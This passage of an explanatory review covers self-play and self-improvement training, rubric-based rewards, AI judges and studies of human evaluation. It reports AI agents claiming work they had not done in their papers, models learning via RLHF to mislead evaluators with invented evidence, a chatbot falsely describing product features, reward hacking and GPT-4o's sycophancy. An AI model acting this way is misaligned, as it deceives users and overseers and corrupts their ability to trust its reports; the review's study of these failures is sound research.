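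Li and colleagues find that R-Zero, too, typically stops improving or declines after about three rounds. The early gains can also come with losses in other abilities. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after R-Zero training. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.4% to 14.9%, but its score on the strictest measure of following instructions fell from 43.1% to 37.6%.

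### Checking the question instead of the answer

In Absolute Zero, the interpreter supplies the right answers and throws out programs that do not work. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two functions in *Survive or Collapse* to find out which one keeps training stable.

The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and started it with 32 example tasks. As proposer, the model wrote a Python function and an input, and as solver, it predicted the output 16 times. A filter called the gate admitted a task to training only if the program ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every response the software could parse entered training.

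The researchers also varied the rewards. The solver received either 1 for matching the interpreter's output or the share of the 16 answers that agreed with its own. The proposer always received more when the solver failed, but failure meant disagreeing with the interpreter in some runs and with the proposer's claimed output in others. The researchers then repeated the experiment in a much simpler language with 15 operators, in which every valid program produces exactly one whole number.

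| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Python, gate on | Python, gate off | Simple language, gate on | Simple language, gate off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Right answers | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Its own claim | Right answers | not run | 0.006 | not run | 0.58 |

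Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simple language. With the gate on, the model improved under every combination of rewards tested. With the gate off, it lost nearly all its ability to predict Python output, even when the solver's reward came from the interpreter.

The third row is surprising because, with the gate on, accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 even though neither reward used a correct answer. The only outside information about each new task was whether the program ran and gave the same output when run again.

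Without the gate, rewarding agreement can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose the right output is 12, and of the 16 answers, ten are 7, four are 12 and two are other values. Each 7 gets a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and each 12 gets 0.25. The average reward is 0.46. GRPO makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so training favours 7 and makes 12 less likely. Once all 16 answers are 7, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training no longer corrects the mistake. In the Python runs without the gate, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the model's answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost always wrong.

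Rewarding right answers failed in Python for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output was random because it depended, for example, on the order in which Python stores some data. Rewards for predicting such output carried no useful information. In the simple language, where a program always gives the same output, models rewarded for right answers stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, but models rewarded for agreement still got worse. Programs with random output therefore cannot fully explain why rewarding agreement failed.

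The mechanism is less clear than the result. Pu and colleagues suggest that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. Yet the agreement runs collapsed faster when they scored the proposer against the interpreter, a method that favours clean, well-structured programs. They infer that clean tasks let the solver reach a false consensus sooner. Both explanations could be true, but they are hard to reconcile. The runs also lasted at most 700 steps, and Gupta and Joshi's survey found that training on the most common answer could look stable for longer than that before it collapsed.

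The gate could make some mistakes before accuracy on separate test problems collapsed. When it let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, test accuracy hardly changed, although the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. At 40%, the average score on a broader mix of tests was 0.329, compared with 0.313 before training, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

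The theory of noisy verifiers would not predict this. The gate's J is the share of good programs it admits minus the share of bad ones. J is still 0.6 when the gate admits 40% of the bad programs, and a positive J should still allow slow learning. But the theory assumes a fixed set of questions. In self-play, a bad task that the gate admits also changes the proposer, which then writes more bad tasks.

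### Running out of new questions

Even with a perfect gate, the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. It learned quickly from new tasks for about the first 160 steps, then more slowly from older ones. By step 440, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the training pool, mostly because the proposed tasks no longer suited the solver's level. Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

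R-Zero's questions also became less varied, though the decline is less obvious. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of word pairs in the questions, and their score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. The score later rose again, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. The questions also got harder, largely because of their length.

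Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the repetition penalty, which compares the wording of questions only within a single batch. The Challenger can avoid the penalty by reusing a question from an earlier round, or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation. Their system, R-Diverse, stores earlier questions and compares questions by the short programs that would solve them. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. R-Diverse used two more pretrained models but no new human questions, so an engineering fault caused some of R-Zero's decline.

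Yu and colleagues' system, R-Few, adds a little human data instead. It draws on 1% or 5% of a public set of 232,000 questions and answers (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples). Each time the Challenger writes a question, R-Few gives it zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. The Solver trains on human and synthetic questions of medium difficulty. The variety and length of the Challenger's questions then stay stable.

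| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The numbers are averages over the same nine tests as before. The larger model did about as well with a twentieth of the human data as with all of it, while the smaller model did better with the full set. For both models, most of the gain over the untrained model came without any human examples, and adding the examples raised scores by one to three points.

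The examples also affect what the model becomes good at. When Yu and colleagues drew them from one subject at a time, each subject's examples tended to help most with that subject. They see this as a way for developers to steer self-play. It takes little effort, but it gives control to whoever picks the examples, not to the people who wrote them.

SPADE tests the same idea at a larger scale, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. The model first reads a passage from a collection of 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. It then writes a whole training environment, which is a small game or simulated office tool with code that tracks the situation and gives the reward. It also writes a hint. An environment scores higher if the model does much better with the hint than without it, since that suggests the task is possible but not yet easy.

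| Training of the 30-billion-parameter model | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| About 400 environments built by people | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |

The second row suggests that people who write tasks will lose bargaining power. A model that designed its own environments improved far more than one trained on a large hand-built set, and the advantage was greater at 30 billion parameters than at 4 or 8 billion. People still wrote the tests used to compare the models, and Liu and colleagues also used those tests to choose SPADE's best checkpoint, which probably inflates its score somewhat.

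The documents also made the environments more varied. SPADE produced 68 effectively distinct environments per hundred with the documents and 4 without them. At one point, the version without documents wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row, a repetition that a person glancing at the tasks would have noticed quickly.

Stronger models may not overcome this lack of variety by themselves. In their paper on data scarcity, Yu and colleagues asked several recent models to invent 1,000 queries without examples. GPT-5.5 produced only about 11 effectively distinct kinds, and DeepSeek-V4 produced 12. Prompting with an existing dataset raised the figure to 29, compared with 20 in a reference pool of 175 human-written examples. A small amount of human text can therefore lead a model to produce more variety than the text itself contains.

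### What "zero data" leaves out

Some projects claim to need no human data, and others claim to need no check. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, makes the first claim. It used one 3-billion-parameter Llama model as both the challenger, which wrote instructions, and the solver, which followed them. A reward model scored the answers. The solver was trained to raise the score, and the challenger was trained to write instructions that would lower it.

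GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers better than the original's 40.6% of the time. This is an improvement, because the comparison allows ties and the original model would beat itself only a third of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a set of instructions that an OpenAI model had mostly written from a small number of human examples, reached 40.9%. So the model's own instructions were about as useful as a stronger model's, though neither helped very much.

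The method removed only the training prompts. It started with a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and the reward came from another model that had learned from preference data. The researchers wrote the prompt that told the challenger what to do. They also wrote a seven-point scoring guide because, with an earlier reward model, the solver had learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not anyone would want code.

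Another weakness is that neither the reward model nor the scoring guide checks figures against anything outside the models. In one published exchange, the challenger asked for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres, and the solver stated that the pressure there is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is about 11 times. Kuba and colleagues accept that, without verifiable rewards, the quality of the reward model limits their method.

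G-Zero removes the reward model too. A Proposer writes a question and a hint, and a Generator answers the question. The software then measures how much less likely the Generator would have been to write that answer had it seen the hint:

hint score = average over the answer's tokens of [ln(probability without the hint) − ln(probability with the hint)]

If a typical token in the answer has a probability of 50% without the hint and 40% with it, the score is ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22. The Proposer gets a high reward when the score is high. The Generator then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer this answer to the one it gave without the hint.

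The score measures how much a hint changes the answer, and a misleading hint can change it as much as a helpful one. Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method approaches the best possible policy, but the proof assumes that the hinted answers are better most of the time, and no step in the loop checks this. The gains were small. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. Four of the seven measures are different ways of scoring the same instruction-following test.

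G-Zero's filters also reflect a good deal of human judgement. They penalise hints longer than about 200 characters, discard hinted answers more than two and a half times as long as the unaided ones, and remove repetitive text. Each rule guards against a form of reward hacking that people have seen before, so the model still benefits from earlier human judgement even though it is trained without a judge.

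All these systems start from a model pretrained on trillions of words that people wrote. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts from random parameters instead. A generator writes programs in a tiny computer language. A learner receives only the programs' output, as a string of bytes, and tries to predict each byte from the ones before it.

The researchers rewarded the generator when its output would push the learner's parameters in the direction they had been moving over the second half of training so far. Patterns that build on earlier learning score well. Noise scores poorly because it pushes in no consistent direction, as do patterns the learner has already mastered, because they hardly push at all. Rewarding difficulty instead would have favored random bytes, which are as difficult as possible but teach nothing.

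The generator discovered the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. Random sampling of programs would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. More strikingly, the learner got steadily better at predicting English text, images, speech and music that had never been part of its training, and its error fell with computation in a regular way. Cowsik and colleagues explain this by splitting what a model learns from data into two parts:

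error = floor + A / N^α + B / F^β + C / S^γ

Here N is the size of the model, F is the amount of information about particular facts, and S is the amount of general structure, such as repetition and nesting, that many kinds of data share. The other letters are constants. Self-play can increase S without limit but cannot increase F, because computation on invented programs cannot reveal facts such as the name of a river. The researchers say that facts about a particular world must come from interaction with that world.

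This is the strongest claim to independence from human data in any of these experiments, but the models are by far the weakest, all below 25 million parameters. The independence also isn't quite complete, because the researchers picked the reward after trying several and tuned their settings on web text and DNA sequences, though the models never trained on either. For text and code, a simpler method that trains on the output of hand-designed grammars worked better than self-play.

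| System | What it does without | What people had already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Human problems and answer keys | A pretrained model, the Python interpreter, rules for valid tasks |
| R-Zero | Human problems and any outside check on answers | A pretrained model, the repetition penalty |
| Language Self-Play | Training prompts | An instruction-trained model, a reward model, a challenger prompt, a scoring guide |
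| G-Zero | Verifiers and judges | Pretrained models, filters against known tricks |
| Zero-data pretraining | Natural data in training | The tiny language, the reward, settings tuned on natural data |

People also wrote or collected the tests on which each system showed its improvement. These systems do depend on people, but developers already own or can download nearly everything in the last column, so the original suppliers have almost no control over what happens next.

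### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that language models, like AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, should learn by acting and observing the consequences. Silver led the work on both systems, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that training on human data mostly teaches a model what people already know, and that the supply of good data is running out. They see human ratings as a further limit, because raters who judge ideas without trying them out will not reward a better idea that they fail to recognise.

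If they are right, human feedback is a bottleneck that developers have good reason to remove. SPADE supports their view about tasks, since a model learned more from environments it made itself than from a large set built by people. Zero-data pretraining supports their view about text, at least for general structure. R-Zero's fading gains and AERO's falling label accuracy look like evidence against their view.

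But a model that votes on its own answers is not learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, because nothing outside the model responds. A Python interpreter does respond, though only within a very narrow world, and the systems that used one had a more reliable signal to learn from. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, feedback on whether a program ran and gave the same output each time was enough to make the difference between steady improvement and collapse. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against closed loops than against learning from experience. They show that a model needs feedback from outside itself, which could come from a person but also from a compiler, a laboratory instrument or a customer who does or doesn't come back.

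The argument has less support outside code and mathematics. In their review of the field, Yu and colleagues find that self-play studies cluster in areas where a program can check the answer. G-Zero and Language Self-Play were tested outside those areas, and their gains were small. The models were also small, with at most 30 billion parameters, and SPADE's gains grew with model size. Results for the strongest current models could be quite different.

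When a model learns from experience, human control also depends on who provides that experience. A developer who trains a model in a simulated office decides what the office contains and which outcomes earn a reward, and can change either without asking raters. Outsiders have leverage only where the model must learn from something they can withhold, such as access to a hospital's patients or a company's live systems.

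## Experiments on tasks that no program can check

Dependence on human judgement should last longest in law, medicine, writing and research, where tasks rarely have an answer key and outcomes can be slow to appear or hard to attribute. A compiler reports an error within seconds, but a lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract holds up in court, and many patients recover regardless of what their doctor advised. Developers have tried to reduce this dependence by asking experts to write rubrics instead of rating answers, and having an AI judge do the grading.

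### How a rubric becomes a reward

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. A doctor writes four criteria for a good answer and gives each a weight. An AI judge then scores two answers against these criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +5 | Yes | No |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | +3 | Yes | Yes |
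| Tells him to keep his father at rest | +2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −6 | No | Yes |

The reward adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total of the positive weights, so that a perfect answer earns 1:

reward = (sum of weights met) / (sum of positive weights)

Answer A's reward is (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Answer B's reward is (3 + 2 − 6) / 10 = −0.1, even though it meets as many of the positive criteria as A does. GRPO can then turn these rewards into advantages, as it does with rewards from a verifier.

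*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewords the negative criterion as something a good answer does, here "does not suggest waiting", and gives it a positive weight. With a weight of +6, the total becomes 16, and the two answers earn 0.875 and about 0.31. The change makes no difference to training with GRPO, because it shifts and scales every reward for the question by the same amounts. GRPO cancels the shift by subtracting the group's mean and the scaling by dividing by the standard deviation.

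Reinforcement learning with a verifier is a special case of reinforcement learning with a rubric, where the rubric has only one criterion and a program checks it. With several criteria, an answer can earn partial credit, and readers can see which criteria it lost points on.

### What rubrics added in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, one of the firms that supplied InstructGPT's contractors, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions, and did the same with science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against a rubric. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 criteria per question, usually from a reference answer already in the dataset.

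In the simplest baseline, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the judge also gave a single score from 1 to 10, but saw the rubric first. This method beat the baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Combining the criteria with a weighted sum did somewhat worse than letting the judge decide how much each one mattered. Using one general list for every question, with items such as "response is concise", also did worse than writing a rubric for each question.

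HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, nearly ten for each conversation. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it. Gunjal and colleagues could therefore compare the clinicians' rubrics with ones written by a model. They trained the same small Qwen model on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

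| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Clinicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model that was shown a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the clinicians'. Gunjal and colleagues emphasise that the score dropped to 32.0% when the model had no reference answer, and conclude that expert guidance is crucial. Their test of several models writing rubrics without reference answers weakens that conclusion, because GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the result with the clinicians' rubrics. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might close the gap.

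However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded HealthBench, so a model could have scored well by learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which avoid this problem because they have an answer key.

In a further set of runs, changing the details of the rubrics moved the score by at most 2.3 percentage points. Removing the negative criteria left it unchanged at 37.2%, removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance raised it to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model-written negative criteria were too vague to help, since writing a good one requires knowing which mistakes are common or dangerous. A doctor who has seen patients wait too long with chest pain may still write better negative criteria than a model.

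Some of the model-written rubrics also contain errors that an expert would probably have caught. One question in the science dataset asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled version of "emulsifiers". The reference answer says only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. From this the model wrote seven criteria, one of which rewards explaining how immulcifiers, which do not exist, could change solubility.

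### Experts as editors

By 2026 some projects had models draft the rubrics and experts correct them. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15, on subjects such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and said what each study would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 turned their replies into task descriptions and detailed rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits, about seven per study.

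*EnGRICH* (2026) uses people's written critiques to improve an AI judge, but a model writes the rubric for each pair of answers. The rubric lists one to five points that a good critique should cover. The model writes it without access to the human critiques or people's preferences between the answers.

Rubrics are also useful for tasks that do have an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. It describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical arguments even when the final answer is correct. It also cites an experiment in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

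### A model that trains on its own research

Multi-Agent Self-Supervision, or MASS, removes people from both the rubric and the marking. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, developed it at the Japanese company Sakana AI and the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted a method for open-ended research in which even experts might be unable to assess a model's work reliably. One model does the research, judges it and decides how to organise it better:

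1. The model writes a plan that divides a research task among copies of itself and specifies what each copy reports back.
2. The copies carry out the plan and produce code, results and a report.
3. The model compares the work with its best previous attempt, and uses its own criticism to revise the plan.
4. After several revisions, it carries out the best plan 18 times, compares the results in pairs and ranks them with the Bradley–Terry formula.
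5. The researchers fine-tune the model on records of the 15 highest-ranked attempts, with the plan removed from the instructions, so that it learns to organise the work without being told how.

A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model went through two cycles with eight tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics that GPT-5.5 had written. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the trained model's work with the original's on three new tasks. They preferred the trained model's work in 53.9% of their judgements after one cycle and 69.9% after two.

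On four public research benchmarks, none scored by human judges, the trained model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's.

| Benchmark | Who or what scored it | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | A program that ran the submitted code | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| DSBench | A program that compared predictions with hidden data | 0.473 | 0.482 |
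| MLR-Bench | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.58 out of 10 | 2.40 out of 10 |
| AstaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a rubric | 0.053 | 0.067 |

A model can raise its score per token by scoring higher or by writing less, and the headline ratio combines both effects. On DSBench, the score rose only 2%, so most of the gain there came from shorter output. Programs scored two of the four benchmarks, so only MLR-Bench and AstaBench provide evidence about work that programs cannot check.

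On MLR-Bench and AstaBench, the trained model improved mainly by finishing more reports, since a missing report scores zero. On MLR-Bench, the original model delivered 31 of 60 papers and the trained model delivered 50, but the average score of the delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, the number of delivered reports rose from 60 to 91 out of 120, and their average score also fell. The lower averages do not prove that the trained model's work got worse, because it may have been finishing harder tasks, but there is no sign that its work got better. The model did not divide the work among copies of itself in any MLR-Bench run, so teamwork cannot explain the gain there. On two coding benchmarks, its scores fell by one or two points.

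Finishing a paper is still a useful skill, and the model learned it from its own judgements. It also became a better judge, at least by the standards of other AI models. Its agreement with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 73% to 93% over the two cycles, although the researchers had not trained it to judge.

They also tested whether poor judgement was slowing the loop. Replacing the small Qwen judge with GPT-5.5 helped less than using GPT-5.5 both to judge the work and to revise the plans. They concluded that the speed of improvement depended more on the model's ability to act on criticism than on the quality of the criticism. If that holds more widely, better human feedback would not have sped up this loop much.

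### How AI judges can be gamed, and some repairs

Models can learn to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, as they do with reward models and verifiers. *Reward Engine* (2026) notes that AI judges are sensitive to presentation and to the order of the answers. Some have given high marks to long medical answers that belonged to a different question.

Judges who see only a finished report are especially easy to mislead. In *Into the Unknown*, nine AI agents each wrote one paper per problem for all 15 problems, and 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check. Most often, a paper claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. The AI judge could catch this because it received the code and logs along with the paper. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise warns against relying on an AI reviewer alone, and adds a second kind of review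 that considers the files behind a paper.

Rubrics partly keep AI judges from being swayed by answers that only make a good impression, because they ask narrower questions. Gunjal and colleagues asked AI judges of several sizes to score medical answers that practitioners had approved, along with versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse. With a rubric, judges of every size were more likely to score the approved answer above the worsened one, and the smallest judges improved most.

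Another repair is to find the judge's flaws before the model in training can exploit them. *Reward Engine* tests a reward against counterexamples, fixes the failures, and reruns all the earlier cases to check that each fix has not broken something else, as programmers do when they test software. The reward stays frozen while it is in use, which prevents drift but also means that it cannot be corrected if the model finds a new trick.

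*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) instead lets the rubric change along with the agent it judges. The paper instructs the judge to assess one behaviour at a time and not to guess whether the agent succeeded overall, since that guess could bias every other mark. The judge must also quote any offending action word for word, which makes invented violations easy to detect.

A frozen judge keeps the same errors, which a model can learn to exploit, while a judge that changes may move away from what people wanted. Somebody has to look at the work from time to time to find out whether either is happening.

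### Is there a growing gap?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but point out that most evaluations of its progress use tasks with easily checked results.

Their main evidence is an experiment that all three helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 in AI model credit and additional computing credit. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission. The agent completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers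 rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

*Into the Unknown* also supports the claim that a gap exists. None of the 135 papers its agents wrote met all the scientists' conditions, although the agents knew those conditions from the start. That standard was strict, but even on integrity alone, every paper by six of the nine agents failed.

The experiments do not fit very well with the idea that the gap comes from the lack of a good judge, a role human experts could fill. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get reviews from AI tools as they worked. Across dozens of rounds, the agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They had much of the criticism they needed but did not use it well, much as the MASS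 experiments would suggest.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, instead tested AI agents on a task with a measurable result. They asked the agents to invent a training technique as effective as one from a recent human paper that the models had not seen. The agents could run experiments and measure the improvement, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the gain from the human technique. So agents can fail at a task that requires a new idea even when they can measure their progress. Kapoor and colleagues may partly be describing a gap between agents' ability to improve a known method and their ability to find a new one.

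The word "growing" is harder to support, because each of these experiments measured performance only once. AI performance on some open-ended work is improving quickly. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models doubled their average HealthBench score within a year, though their performance dropped by a third in the worst cases and remained unreliable in emergencies. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the integrity check on 6 of 15 papers, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and AI judges tend to favour their own work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly, which could show whether the gap is widening.

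The human reviews also have weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Newer models have also replaced the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested.

### Fewer judgements, from rarer people

Yang, Xerri and colleagues argue in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) that human feedback may stop being informative once models reach human ability. That does not yet appear to have happened in research, where the agents fell short of standards that scientists had already written down. A rubric based on those standards could also be used for training. An all-or-nothing reward would give every paper a zero and leave GRPO with no training signal, but a reward for the share of conditions met would distinguish better papers from worse ones.

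These experiments require little human work. In the HealthBench experiment, each pass through 3,500 conversations, with 16 answers per conversation, produces 56,000 answers to score. The clinicians wrote their criteria once and scored none of those answers. The ten scientists' conditions were enough for 135 papers, and an AI judge did the grading in about 63 hours. But people with this expertise are much harder to replace than InstructGPT's contractors were. Each scientist had to be a leading author of the original paper or know it as well as one.

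Experts who are hard to replace have some leverage over new rubrics, but very little over existing ones. HealthBench and *Into the Unknown* are public, so their contributors cannot withdraw them. Published expert answers can also substitute for the experts, since a model with access to such answers wrote rubrics as useful as the clinicians' own. This evidence comes mainly from medicine. Gunjal and colleagues tested only medicine and science, and experts in law or creative writing could be harder to replace because good answers in those fields may vary more.

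Rubric writers might also be able to steer a model, since a single criterion affects every answer to its question, but a developer can use an expert's criteria without adopting the expert's priorities. A doctor who assigns a weight of −6 to dangerous advice states a priority that thousands of separate ratings might never make clear. Yet the best-performing method left the weighting to the AI judge, and removing the importance labels did not lower the score. The expert would have to study the trained model's answers to notice that its priorities differed.

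## Studies of how well people judge AI output

An expert who must approve a trained model's answers has very little control if they approve bad answers as easily as good ones. Researchers can measure how well people judge answers by giving them outputs known to be correct or incorrect and counting the wrong verdicts.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then applied reinforcement learning to both, using a reward that imitated human approval, and compared how people judged the models' outputs before and after this training.

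In the question task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

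For the questions, the reward came from a reward model trained on either people's verdicts on similar arguments or the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
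|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the share that was correct barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

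The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. The trained model's arguments had fewer internal contradictions, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

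### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. During training, the software cut each story to a few hundred tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score only how an argument sounded. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

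They then gave both models the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they truncated the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The original result was therefore fragile even with truncated stories.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that many developers' training software truncates text, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. That situation is reasonable to study, but their paper presented the set-up as standard practice and did not mention the truncation or the withheld story.

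Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF. Their criticism also does little to undermine the figures from before reinforcement learning. Evaluators accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers and nearly 30% of the wrong programs even before the models had been trained to win approval.

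### Asking for the rating too early

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, made missing information the subject of the experiment. They trained small Llama chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the details of the products. A larger model played the shoppers and supplied the ratings. The researchers measured how well each shopper really did:

- A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.
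- An unsuitable product scores −1.
- Buying nothing scores 0.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and the cheapest one costs $800. Buying one for $1,000 scores 0.8, and buying a television that isn't 8K scores −1.

When a chatbot was trained on ratings that simulated shoppers gave at the end of the conversation, their satisfaction rose but their true score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. When the shoppers instead rated the chatbot after learning how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and the true score rose together. A study with real participants also favoured the chatbot trained on these later ratings.

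The simulated shoppers wanted the same things in both cases, so changing when they were asked was enough to make their feedback useful instead of harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested RLHF models from the same project and found that the training had made them more indifferent to the truth. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a current model might behave better or deceive more skilfully.

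### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

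Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave the evaluation and user-test results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

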